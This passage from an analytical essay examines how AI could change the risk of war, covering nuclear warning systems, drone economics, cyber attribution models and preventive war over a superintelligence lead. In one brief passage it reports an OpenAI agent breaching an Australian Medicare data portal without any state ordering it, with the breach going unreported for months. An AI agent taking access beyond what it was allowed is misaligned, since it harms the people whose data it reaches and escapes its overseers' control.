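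AI could itself weaken this confidence. Drones and software that combines data from many sensors might track mobile missile launchers on land, and networks of underwater sensors might find submarines. A state that thought its weapons were becoming easier to find would have more reason to use them early in a crisis. But to destroy a launcher, the attacker also has to pass its location to a weapon, which has to arrive before the launcher moves, and a disarming attack has to do this to nearly all the launchers at once. At sea, small underwater drones have limited power, and the physics of underwater communication makes it hard to follow a submarine in real time. Horowitz therefore doubts that AI will soon make nuclear forces easy to destroy, though he accepts that faster progress could prove him wrong.

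Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) took a similarly mixed view in an earlier paper, *A Stable Nuclear Future*, which examined AI in nuclear command, in the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons and in conventional forces. They warned that uncrewed nuclear vehicles could cause accidents and that conventional uses could make a first strike more tempting. They also expected that well-chosen automation could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time.

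Horowitz adds in his 2026 article that the danger depends on how far people trust the technology. Armies may trust a new system too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and learn to judge it accurately only with experience. He thinks the early period of overconfidence is the most dangerous. In an experiment he cites, people monitoring a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events it did not report, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully reliable instruments.

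Horowitz says there is too little evidence to test these predictions, because states have barely begun to use AI in nuclear operations. But the Soviet case suggests that leaders' confidence in their ability to retaliate matters more than the size of their arsenal. The Soviet Union had many thousands of warheads when it developed Perimeter, but its leaders feared a strike that would kill them before they could respond. A system like Perimeter might have made them more patient, since leaders who are sure of retaliation after their deaths can wait to see whether a warning is real.

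### Does an attacker's advantage cause war?

Many warnings about speed draw on an older belief, that wars are more likely when attacking is easier than defending. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known version of this argument in 1978. To test it, Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, compared two periods of European history:

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
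|---|---|---|
| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 | 4 |
| Such wars per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | Under 10 months |

Fearon judged from the wars themselves whether conditions favoured attack or defence. In the earlier period, armies spent years besieging fortresses and usually gained little, which suggests that defence was stronger. Armies in the later period moved faster and often won by a few decisive battles, suggesting that attack had become stronger. Yet the great powers fought each other much less often in the later period.

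His explanation is that stronger attackers make war riskier for both sides. In the eighteenth century a king who lost a war might lose a border town, but after Napoleon he might find an enemy army in his capital. In Fearon's example, two cautious states each have an even chance of total victory or total defeat, and each would accept a quarter of the disputed territory rather than fight. If a stalemate is as likely as either extreme, war is less risky, and each wants about a third. Less extreme outcomes therefore shrink the bargaining range from half the territory to just over a third, which makes war more likely.

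This is a serious problem for the usual belief, but it does not overturn it. The later period contains only four wars between great powers, and the diplomatic settlement of 1815 may account for much of the peace. It is also hard to judge the strength of attack by how wars turned out. If nineteenth-century leaders fought only when they expected a quick victory, their wars would have been short even if attacking was not generally easier. Fearon also found evidence for the usual belief. Nuclear weapons, which make conquest harder, have coincided with peace between the great powers. In one dataset, 59 of the 67 wars since 1815 were between neighbours or states less than 150 miles apart by sea. The belief would predict this if distance helps defenders, but neighbours also have more to quarrel about.

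The finding suggests that leaders may become more cautious if they expect a fast, AI-enabled war to destroy the loser. It gives no reason to expect fewer accidental wars. Fearon also points out that better transport can make outcomes more extreme and increase the advantage of striking first, and that these effects work against each other. Faster AI-enabled forces could have both effects.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, question the related belief that a greater advantage for attackers always leaves states worse off. In their model, two identical states decide how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. States do best when defence is very strong, because they can keep the peace cheaply. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterrence then requires large armies and any war is long and destructive. When attack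 is very strong, war is likely but short, and afterwards the winner no longer needs to arm against its rival.

The model is consistent with the view that offensive advantage causes war. As the advantage grows from one extreme to the other, certain peace gives way to certain war. States do better in the later stages partly because one of them disappears. Qin Shi Huang conquered China's warring states in nine years and ended more than two centuries of fighting, but the conquered states did not survive to benefit. Bressler and colleagues themselves urge caution, because leaders have often expected a quick victory and ended up in years of attrition, as Japan did in China in 1937 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980.

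Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict*, makes an argument that may help reconcile much of this evidence. He argues that the balance between attack and defence affects whether states that already have a motive for war will act on it, but does not cause war by itself. He finds this idea even in theories that officially reject it, including the view that the prospect of a blitzkrieg makes war more likely. If he is right, faster weapons are most dangerous between states that already have a serious dispute. This fits Mearsheimer's distinction between military and political reasons for war.

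### Faster warning

AI could also give leaders more time to think by recognising a missile launch or ruling out a false alarm sooner. Software can also process far more sensor data than a watch officer can. Officers who distrusted a good system would lose these benefits, so Horowitz also treats too little trust as a danger.

How much leaders should believe an alarm depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a system catches every real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, about 99 per cent of alarms are false. In a crisis, leaders might already put the chance of an attack that day at 5 per cent, and the same alarm should raise their estimate to 98 per cent. But if unusual military activity during the crisis causes false alarms on one day in ten, the estimate should rise only to about 34 per cent, close to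 the level at which A would strike first in the earlier example.

There have been too few nuclear crises to measure well how often warning systems raise false alarms during them. Like AI forecasts, AI warning systems would have few real cases to learn from, and others could deliberately deceive them. A system could therefore work well for years and still fail in a crisis. A state that cannot identify who interfered with its warning system may also blame the wrong country.

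### Human approval and agreed pauses

The most popular remedy is to require a human decision before any nuclear launch, which would rule out a fully automatic version of Perimeter. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a "human in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain, France and China have also said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. Armies want weapons that work, which gives them their own reason to comply.

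But a promise to keep launch decisions under human control does not cover the warning systems behind those decisions, or a conventional war that begins through automated responses. Automation bias could also turn human approval into a formality. Petrov was useful because he was willing to disbelieve a computer's warning, and a rule cannot guarantee that another officer would do the same. The United States and China have struggled to agree on what human control means. Other states cannot see how much a weapon's software can do without human approval, and the states most afraid of a first strike have the least reason to sign an agreement.

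Horowitz also suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. States would tell each other about these weapons and share information after accidents. He thinks the naval agreement only slightly reduced the risk of accidental conflict, and that the new one would work best in peacetime. Governments may refuse to share details that would help a rival improve its own AI.

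States could also agree to hold back automated responses for a set time after an unexplained incident, while their leaders talk. With the smaller first-strike advantage, the pause could prevent a war, because A and B both prefer peace and only need to learn that no attack is coming. With the larger advantage, each side would gain by breaking the pause, so neither could safely rely on it.

A state can reduce the advantage of striking first without its enemy's cooperation by dispersing its forces, hardening its networks and training its army to fight when those networks fail. If this raised A's chance of winning after being struck first from 30 to 45 per cent, the gap would fall from 30 units to 15, less than the losses from fighting, and a settlement could hold again.

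## When attacks become cheaper and harder to trace

Leaders who have plenty of time to decide may still attack if they expect their losses to be small. Mearsheimer holds that war becomes less likely as the expected losses grow, so anything that reduces them should make war more likely. AI could do this in two ways. Uncrewed weapons can replace expensive aircraft and the people who fly them, and software can help attackers break into networks without revealing who they are.

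### How lower costs narrow the bargaining range

In the running example, A has a 30 per cent chance of winning the province. When each side would lose 10 units by fighting, both prefer any settlement that gives A between 20 and 40 units. Suppose cheaper weapons reduce each side's loss to 2. War is then worth 28 to A and 68 to B, so both prefer a settlement only if it gives A between 28 and 32. If A holds 25 units, it now has a reason to attack, even though it is as likely to lose as before.

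| | Each side loses 10 | Each side loses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares for A that keep the peace | 20 to 40 | 28 to 32 |
| Disagreement about the odds that rules out a deal | More than 20 points | More than 4 points |
| Chance of victory above which a state attacks, if it values peace at 40 | 50% | 42% |
| B risks a low offer if it thinks the chance that A is strong is | Below 60% | Below 88% |

Four points is a small margin. If A puts its chance of winning at 35 per cent and B puts A's chance at 30, A wants 33 units and B will give no more than 32. The officials in Friedman's survey made much larger errors.

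In the last row of the table, B again does not know whether A has a 60 or a 30 per cent chance of winning. To satisfy a strong A, B now has to offer 58 units, which leaves it with 42. If B offers only 28 and A turns out to be strong, B fights a war worth 38 to it, 4 units less than if it had offered 58. When each side lost 10 units by fighting, the same mistake left B 20 units worse off. B therefore has much more reason to risk the low offer when fighting destroys less.

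Smaller military advantages also become dangerous. A first strike that raises A's chance of winning by 10 points leaves room for a settlement if the two sides would lose 20 units between them by fighting, but not if they would lose only 4.

If only A's costs fall, the danger is smaller. A will want at least 28 units, but B will still concede up to 40 to avoid a war that would cost it 10. B can keep the peace by raising A's share from 25 to 28, if it notices that A has become more willing to fight.

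Cheaper wars also do less damage, destroying 4 units each instead of 20, so total destruction would rise only if wars became more than five times as common. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, similarly expects that if machines make fighting cheaper, conflict will become more frequent but less decisive. A battle between robots shows which side has better machines but little about how much hardship either country would accept, so it does less to settle the dispute.

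Gartzke also expects automation to make states more willing to attack civilians, because a state that can no longer hurt its enemy's soldiers will look for other ways to inflict pain. If he is right, some of the harm of war will shift from soldiers to civilians instead of disappearing. His argument is theoretical, since nobody has yet fought a war without human combatants.

A war between great powers might not stay cheap either. Ferguson (2025) argues from history in *Ghost in the Machine* that when technological equals fight for survival, each escalates in response to the other until they need large numbers of people. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, partly attributes the spread of cheap drones to Jevons's paradox, the observation that total consumption of something may rise as it gets cheaper. Cheaper drones might therefore not make the war as a whole cheaper.

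Leaders who overlook this could start wars they would regret. If A holds 25 units and expects to lose only 2 by fighting, it will value war at 28 and attack. If it then loses 10, the war was worth only 20, and A should have stayed at peace.

### RAND's four competitions

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a report for the American research organisation RAND by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed recent analysis of how AI might change the cost of fighting. It examines four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence.

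ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* summarises the argument about quantity with an imaginary air battle. A side with 300 autonomous fighters, each nine times as effective as an enemy aircraft, loses to a side with 950 cheaper, simpler ones.

The calculation uses Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the time of the First World War. It assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft. The larger force then has two advantages, because it fires more shots and each of its aircraft attracts a smaller share of the enemy's fire. Numbers therefore count twice, and a force's strength is the effectiveness of each aircraft multiplied by the square of how many there are:

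- 950 simple aircraft: 1 × 950² = 902,500
- 300 superior aircraft: 9 × 300² = 810,000

The model also predicts how many aircraft survive. The larger force's remaining strength is the difference between the two figures, 92,500, and the square root of that gives about 304 surviving aircraft. The larger force has therefore lost 646 aircraft to destroy 300. A government would find that loss much harder to accept if each aircraft carried a pilot.

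The figure of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D, a propeller aircraft. The RAND researchers think this is about the largest advantage in quality anyone can expect against a sophisticated opponent. Having three times as many aircraft would cancel it, because three squared is nine.

Outnumbering an enemy used to be an expensive way to win. But the researchers estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At those prices, 950 robotic fighters would cost about as much as 202 J-20s, or a third less than 300 J-20s. Robotic aircraft also need no ejection seats or life support, and an air force can store them for years, like missiles.

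ScienceBlog writes that the swarm wins every time, but the 300 superior aircraft would win if they were eleven times as effective instead of nine. The result depends even more on the assumption that any aircraft can fire at any other. If the aircraft met in separate duels, a side's strength would be proportional to its numbers rather than to their square, and the 300 would fight like 2,700 simple aircraft and easily beat 950.

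The RAND researchers themselves expect AI to make targets harder to find. They describe "fog of war machines", software that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed to avoid satellites. To find the real forces, an opponent would have to combine data from many sensors, and no amount of computing power guarantees that it could do so in time. The square law assumes that forces can concentrate their fire, which they cannot do if they cannot find each other, so hiding successfully could reduce the value of numbers.

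Better hiding could make war either less or more likely. An attacker that cannot find the defender's army has less reason to expect a quick victory, which by Mearsheimer's logic should deter it. But the two sides may also disagree more about who would win, and when they expect to lose little money and few lives in a war, even a small disagreement can lead them to fight.

The researchers expect that senior army leaders will continue to set objectives and local units will continue to decide how to achieve them. AI can make headquarters cleverer, but local units will still know things that headquarters does not. The researchers also think AI could eventually favour defenders in cyber operations. At present an attacker needs to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code, but AI could help developers remove flaws before they release the software. However, AI security tools are themselves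 targets, and an attacker who took control of one could gain access to the whole network.

Military writers in China and the United States see an advantage in cheap drones. McCauley (2026), in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, describes a March 2026 article in PLA Daily, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, which uses the square law to argue that drone swarms could win through numbers. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, think that large quantities of cheap uncrewed systems could let the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces. If leaders on both sides believed their own experts, their estimates of their own chances of winning could easily add up to more than 104 per cent, the limit in the example of a cheap war.

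The square law applies equally to attackers and defenders, so large numbers of cheap weapons do not in themselves favour attack. They could matter more by making attrition easier to tolerate, since a leader who expects to lose mostly machines has less reason to avoid a long war.

Such savings may take a long time to arrive. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* cites a 1979 study by the American defence official Norman Augustine, which found that the price of a new fighter had risen about tenfold every 20 years since 1910. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks, using autonomous drones as the case study. But war can speed up the change. After losing many Reaper drones in the war on Iran, the US Air Force hurried its plans for a replacement (Novelly, 2026, *USAF speed up Reaper replacement after heavy losses in Iran*). It wants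 an airframe that costs $10 million, before adding sensors and other systems.

### Are leaders readier to use force when no crew is at risk?

UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making it seem less risky. Several studies partly support this. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) cites research finding that American presidents, national security officials and the American public are more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. These findings show a preference for drones on a particular mission, but they don't show a willingness to start a war.

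RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, examines war more directly, using game theory to model a confrontation between major powers over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chance of success, reducing the economic cost or increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, but each would give America's rivals slightly more reason to use force. The dissertation advises the United States to concentrate on weapons that improve its chance of winning and make mobilisation cheaper, because these would make its promise to defend the third country more credible. It puts less value on making the fighting cheaper.

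The dissertation also tested whether using robots would change Russian public support for a military intervention. Robots made no significant difference, and moral arguments had the most influence. This result is compatible with the American studies, which measured something different. People may prefer robots to soldiers once their country is going to fight, without being more willing to go to war. The dissertation also tested only one scenario, and public opinion may have little effect on an autocrat's decision.

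How a country responds to an attack on its drone also affects the risk of war. Lin-Greenberg ran seven war games with 28 people who had military experience. The teams played American military planners helping an imaginary ally in a territorial dispute with its neighbour. In every game, the neighbour shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the ally's territory. Lin-Greenberg told four randomly chosen teams that the aircraft was a drone, and the other three that it had a crew of four, all of whom had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

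All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes. None of the four that lost a drone did, and they instead proposed measures such as condemning Katunia at the United Nations, moving flights farther from the border or sending fighters to escort the next drone. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) reports that two of the teams that lost a crew also sent troops into enemy territory to recover the wreckage and the bodies.

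Even with only seven games, chance alone would rarely produce this result. If three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes regardless of the crew, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that they would be the three teams with a dead crew. The larger uncertainty is whether elected leaders would respond like these planners, since leaders also have to consider public opinion.

Past incidents suggest that states may retaliate less forcefully for the loss of a drone than for an attack on a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran destroyed an American naval drone worth $130 million. The United States replied with a cyberattack, and President Trump said it would have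 made "a big, big difference" if anyone had been on board.

Drones may therefore make military confrontations more common but each one less likely to grow into a war. The overall risk depends on how much more often states use them. If a state sends drones into danger five times as often as it would have sent crews, and each loss is one-fifth as likely to lead to strikes, the risk stays the same. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if repeated losses seriously reduce a state's ability to operate, which would happen sooner to a state with a small fleet. The games tested only the loss of a machine, and a country whose people die in a drone attack has no similar reason for restraint.

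### The expected price of a covert attack

An attacker can also escape punishment by hiding its part in an attack. Its expected loss is what it spends and loses in the attack itself, plus the punishment multiplied by the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and carries the punishment out.

Suppose A could gain 20 units by secretly sabotaging B's networks. A would lose 5 units by carrying out the operation, and B would inflict a further loss of 40 if it learned that A was responsible.

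| Chance that B identifies A | Expected price | Does A gain by attacking? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 + 36 = 41 | No, it loses 21 |
| 37.5% | 5 + 15 = 20 | It breaks even |
| 30% | 5 + 12 = 17 | Yes, it gains 3 |

If B cannot raise its chance of identifying A above 30 per cent, it has to threaten a punishment of more than 50. That threat may be hard to believe, because the heavier the punishment, the worse it would be to inflict it on the wrong country.

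A state that expects to lose an open war may therefore still attack in secret. If A holds 30 units and open war is worth 20 to it, A will not invade. But it gains from the sabotage if the chance of being identified is 30 per cent. Mearsheimer's claim therefore offers much less reassurance about attacks that the victim cannot trace, although this is not a counterexample, because his claim concerns large conventional attacks.

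### How uncertainty about blame weakens deterrence

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem. (The second author is Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, not the Bruce Bueno de Mesquita who wrote *The War Trap*.) Several states might attack one defender, but at most one has the opportunity at a time. The defender sees imperfect evidence about whether an attack has happened and who did it. It gains from punishing the right state and loses from punishing the wrong one, so it retaliates only when it is confident enough that it has identified the attacker.

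The defender can make three kinds of mistake. It can miss an attack, as Iran did for over a year while the Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at its Natanz nuclear plant. The Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or sabotage by insiders. It can also blame the wrong attacker. In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action against Iraq, three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel took sensitive data from American military computers. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the intrusions seemed to come from. Finally, the defender can see an attack where there is none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be targeting its voter database, but the activity was a test by hackers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired.

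False alarms weaken deterrence because states risk being punished for attacks they didn't make. Suppose A faces a 20 per cent chance of punishment if it doesn't attack and a 50 per cent chance if it does. Attacking raises its risk by only 30 percentage points, which is not enough to deter it in the sabotage example.

The model's main finding is that one state's aggression makes all the others bolder. If North Korea attacks more often, a victim will suspect it more after every attack and suspect other states less. Those states then have less to fear, so they attack more. American authorities say that Russia's military intelligence agency used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Baliga and his colleagues use the model to criticise the American strategy of concentrating on China and Russia, because it could encourage other countries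 to attack and so make China and Russia less suspect.

### When better detection backfires

Baliga and colleagues show that a victim who detects more attacks does not always deter more of them. In their invented example, Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates against a country only if it is more than 75 per cent sure of that country's guilt.

At first Iran misses a third of attacks by Israel and a third of those by Saudi Arabia. All the Israeli attacks it detects look Israeli, while half the Saudi attacks it detects look Israeli and half look Saudi. Israel attacks on 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia on 50 per cent. When an attack looks Israeli, Iran can be 76 per cent sure that Israel did it, and when one looks Saudi, it can be certain that Saudi Arabia did. Iran retaliates in both cases, which deters both countries from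 attacking when they have less to gain.

Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack. But the attacks it used to miss now look Saudi, and deterrence collapses in four steps:

1. An attack that looks Saudi may now be Israeli. Iran is only 38 per cent sure that Saudi Arabia did it, so it stops retaliating after such attacks.
2. Saudi Arabia no longer faces punishment and attacks at every opportunity.
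3. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi. Iran's confidence in Israel's guilt falls from 76 to 62 per cent, so it stops retaliating after these attacks too.
4. Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

The example proves that better detection can backfire, but not that it often does, because the result depends on Iran's confidence starting barely above the level it needs. The model also assumes that attackers know how good the defender's detection is, and a defender that improved its detection secretly could not be worse off.

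Better evidence can also encourage attacks when there is only one suspect. Suppose the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses. An attack that contains the code is certainly North Korean. But when an attack comes from North Korean servers without the code, the United States is less sure than before that North Korea is responsible, so it retaliates less readily. In Baliga and his colleagues' example, American investigators find the code in a quarter of North Korean attacks, and the chance that North Korea attacks rises from 25 to 33 per cent.

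In the model, reducing false alarms or detecting more attacks whose origin is clear always strengthens deterrence. The defender also deters better when it misses an attack altogether than when it detects one but cannot identify the attacker well enough to retaliate, because the unexplained attack casts doubt on the other evidence.

This gives a way to judge AI security tools. A tool that detected more intrusions but couldn't identify who was behind them might weaken deterrence, even if it helped the victim repair the damage. One that ruled out false alarms would strengthen deterrence. Attackers could also use AI to imitate another group's code and language, which would lead victims to blame the wrong group more often.

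In a policy essay, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), the three researchers advise the United States to retaliate hard when an attack's origin is clear and hold back when it is not. Promising to hit back harder after every attack would do less good, because the United States would punish more innocent states. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, found that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker by signalling how much harm it can do in return, even if it cannot identify attackers reliably and they cannot check the signal.

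### AI-assisted intrusions, 2025–26

In November 2025 Anthropic reported the first large spying campaign in which AI did most of the hacking. The company judged with high confidence that a group backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations around the world. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at a few important decisions. The attackers broke into a few of the targets. China denied involvement, and Anthropic published little technical evidence that outsiders could check.

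The campaign shows that AI can reduce the labour an attack needs, which is part of the 5 units in the example. But the attackers also left records with Anthropic, whose model they used. The company noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, investigated for ten days and banned the accounts. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data.

Attackers can avoid leaving such records by running an openly available model on their own computers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Many attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security would stop nearly all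 of those it had seen.

By Baliga and his colleagues' reasoning, this rise could embolden states even if criminals are behind most of it, because a victim has less reason to suspect any one government when more groups are capable of an attack.

An AI agent can also break into a system without any government or criminal wanting it to. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, although no state had ordered it to. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

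The threat of retaliation cannot deter an attack that no government has decided to make, though penalties might lead companies to control their agents better. Such incidents also make it riskier to assume that a state is responsible. If Australia had been in a military crisis in June and had found the breach without knowing the cause, it might have suspected its opponent, as American investigators suspected Iraq in 1998.

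### Can attackers stay hidden?

Governments have identified the attackers behind many major incidents fairly quickly. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea for the hack of Sony Pictures less than four weeks after it came to light in November 2014. Within about two weeks of the cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics opening ceremony, American officials told the Washington Post that Russia was responsible and had tried to frame North Korea. Britain and the United States took longer, until February 2018, to blame Russia for the NotPetya attack of June 2017, which spread from Ukraine and damaged companies around the world.

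These successes may make tracing look easier than it is, because the list leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. But large attacks are probably easier to trace than small ones. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in 2015 that large attacks take more preparation, which gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake, and that victims investigate them harder. Investigators can also narrow down the suspects, because few states have both the ability and a reason to attack a particular target.

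Tracing an attack to a country does not always show who ordered it. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* gives the example of Titan Rain, a series of intrusions into American networks in the early 2000s. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but the attackers could have been Chinese civilians acting on their own, or another country framing China.

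Even when governments knew who was behind an attack, they often punished the attacker lightly. The United States responded to the Sony and NotPetya attacks mainly with sanctions. In the sabotage example, a punishment of 10 would not deter A even if B were certain to identify it, because A would gain 20 and lose only 15 in total. Better attribution, with or without AI, will deter few attacks if victims are unwilling to punish them severely.

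Secrecy also limits what an attacker can gain. If A wants B to hand over part of the province, B has to know the demand comes from A, so anonymous attacks suit theft and sabotage better than coercion. An attacker that wants to keep territory eventually has to claim it. The Russian soldiers who entered Ukraine in March 2014 wore no insignia, and Russia at first denied involvement, but it openly annexed Crimea the same month.

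## A rival's coming AI lead as a reason to attack early

A state may also start a war even if it expects heavy losses and its enemy will know who attacked. It has reason to do so if it expects to be much weaker later and cannot trust its rival to keep to today's terms. This is the commitment problem behind preventive war, and it could become severe if one country were about to pull far ahead in AI.

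### How a future defeat can cause a war now

Suppose the province yields 100 units in each of six periods, not just once. A has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war in the first period but only 20 per cent after that, because B is about to become stronger. Whoever wins a war keeps the province for the remaining periods, and each side loses 10 units by fighting.

If A fights now, war is worth 0.4 × 600 − 10 = 230 units to it.

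The value of peace to A depends on what B will concede later. In the second period, with 500 units left, war would be worth 0.8 × 500 − 10 = 390 to B, so B will leave A no more than 110 of them. Even if B gives up all 100 units in the first period, A gets at most 210 from peace, so it does better to attack, although it will probably lose.

Both sides would prefer a different deal to war. If B gave A the first 100 units and 28 in each later period, A would get 240 in total and B would get 360, while war gives them 230 and 350. But from the second period B could get 390 by fighting, so it would demand better terms. A can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe B's promise of 28 units in each later period.

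Small changes to the example remove A's reason to attack:

| | Value of war now to A | Most A can expect from peace | Does A attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 230 | 210 | Yes |
| A's chance falls only to 25% | 230 | 235 | No |
| Each side loses 30 by fighting | 210 | 230 | No |
| A thinks the shift is only 70% likely | 230 | 240 | No |

If the rest of the example stays the same in each case, A attacks only if its later chance of winning is below 24 per cent, only if each side would lose less than 20 units by fighting, and only if A thinks the shift is more than 80 per cent likely. A slower shift could also allow a settlement. If A's chance fell by four points each period until it reached 20 per cent, B could credibly promise A up to 190 units after the first period instead of 110, and they could settle.

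The example also assumes that victory is permanent and that A cares as much about the sixth period as the first. A leader who thinks mainly about the next year, or who expects the loser to recover and fight again, would wait. Another assumption is that B can offer nothing in advance except the first period's 100 units. If B could add slightly more than 20 units from elsewhere, A would accept peace.

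Poor prospects still restrain A, as Mearsheimer's more careful claim predicts. A would stay at peace if its chance of winning today were below about 37 per cent. But A compares that chance with its chance of winning later, as Japan's leaders did in 1941 when they projected how far their navy would fall behind.

### Superintelligence as a shift in power

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded Scale AI. They argue that no great power would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and answers its critics.

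Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The only country with such AI might develop new weapons faster than others could respond, and might even find a way to neutralise their nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and each generation builds the next. This could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one.

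This would be a much larger shift than the one in the example. If B's superintelligence left A with no chance of winning a later war, B would concede at most 10 units after the first period, and peace would be worth no more than 110 to A. A would then do better to attack today if its chance of victory is above 20 per cent.

Assurances from B would not help much. A state that breaks a treaty today can expect to lose trade and allies, but a dominant state would have little to fear from the rest of the world. Hendrycks and Khoja say Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

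If B could guarantee A a generous share of the wealth that superintelligence produced, A would prefer that to war. Reliable lie detectors might show that B's leaders were sincere in promising this share, but not that they or their successors would remain so. An AI system that refused orders to subjugate other countries would be a stronger guarantee, provided A could inspect it and be sure that B would not replace it.

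*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that threatened states will try sabotage. They could hack a rival's AI project or, if that failed, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think current projects are vulnerable, because security at most laboratories is lax and the largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Powerful states could also block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Missiles can already reach data centres. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

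Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They hope that if every state expects its rivals to wreck any bid for dominance, none will make one. Under MAIM a state threatens to strike before a rival's project succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. To make this less dangerous, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to discuss which projects they would not tolerate, keep any sabotage minor at first, and verify what happens in each other's data centres.

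Some states may lack the means for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja write that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its best models. Such a country could be in A's position, with poor odds now and worse ones later.

### Would threats of sabotage keep the peace?

States may not know when to act. As AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out, spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and is far harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model developed with much less money and computing hardware than leading American ones. Senior American officials said it had surprised them.

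A state could miss a rival's breakthrough or wrongly believe that one had happened. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, Washington might conclude that China was close to superintelligence and respond with sabotage. In the example, a false report that raised A's estimate of the shift from 70 to 85 per cent would be enough to start a war. Each side might also attack because it expected the other to panic and attack first.

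Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They add that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They are right that poor information is dangerous in any race, but a false alarm has more serious consequences when states have a policy of sabotaging threatening projects.

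Even with good information, the threat might not deter a state. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival wreck it. It may therefore continue anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would warn everyone else. This gives good reason to expect a slower race, but less reason to expect no race at all.

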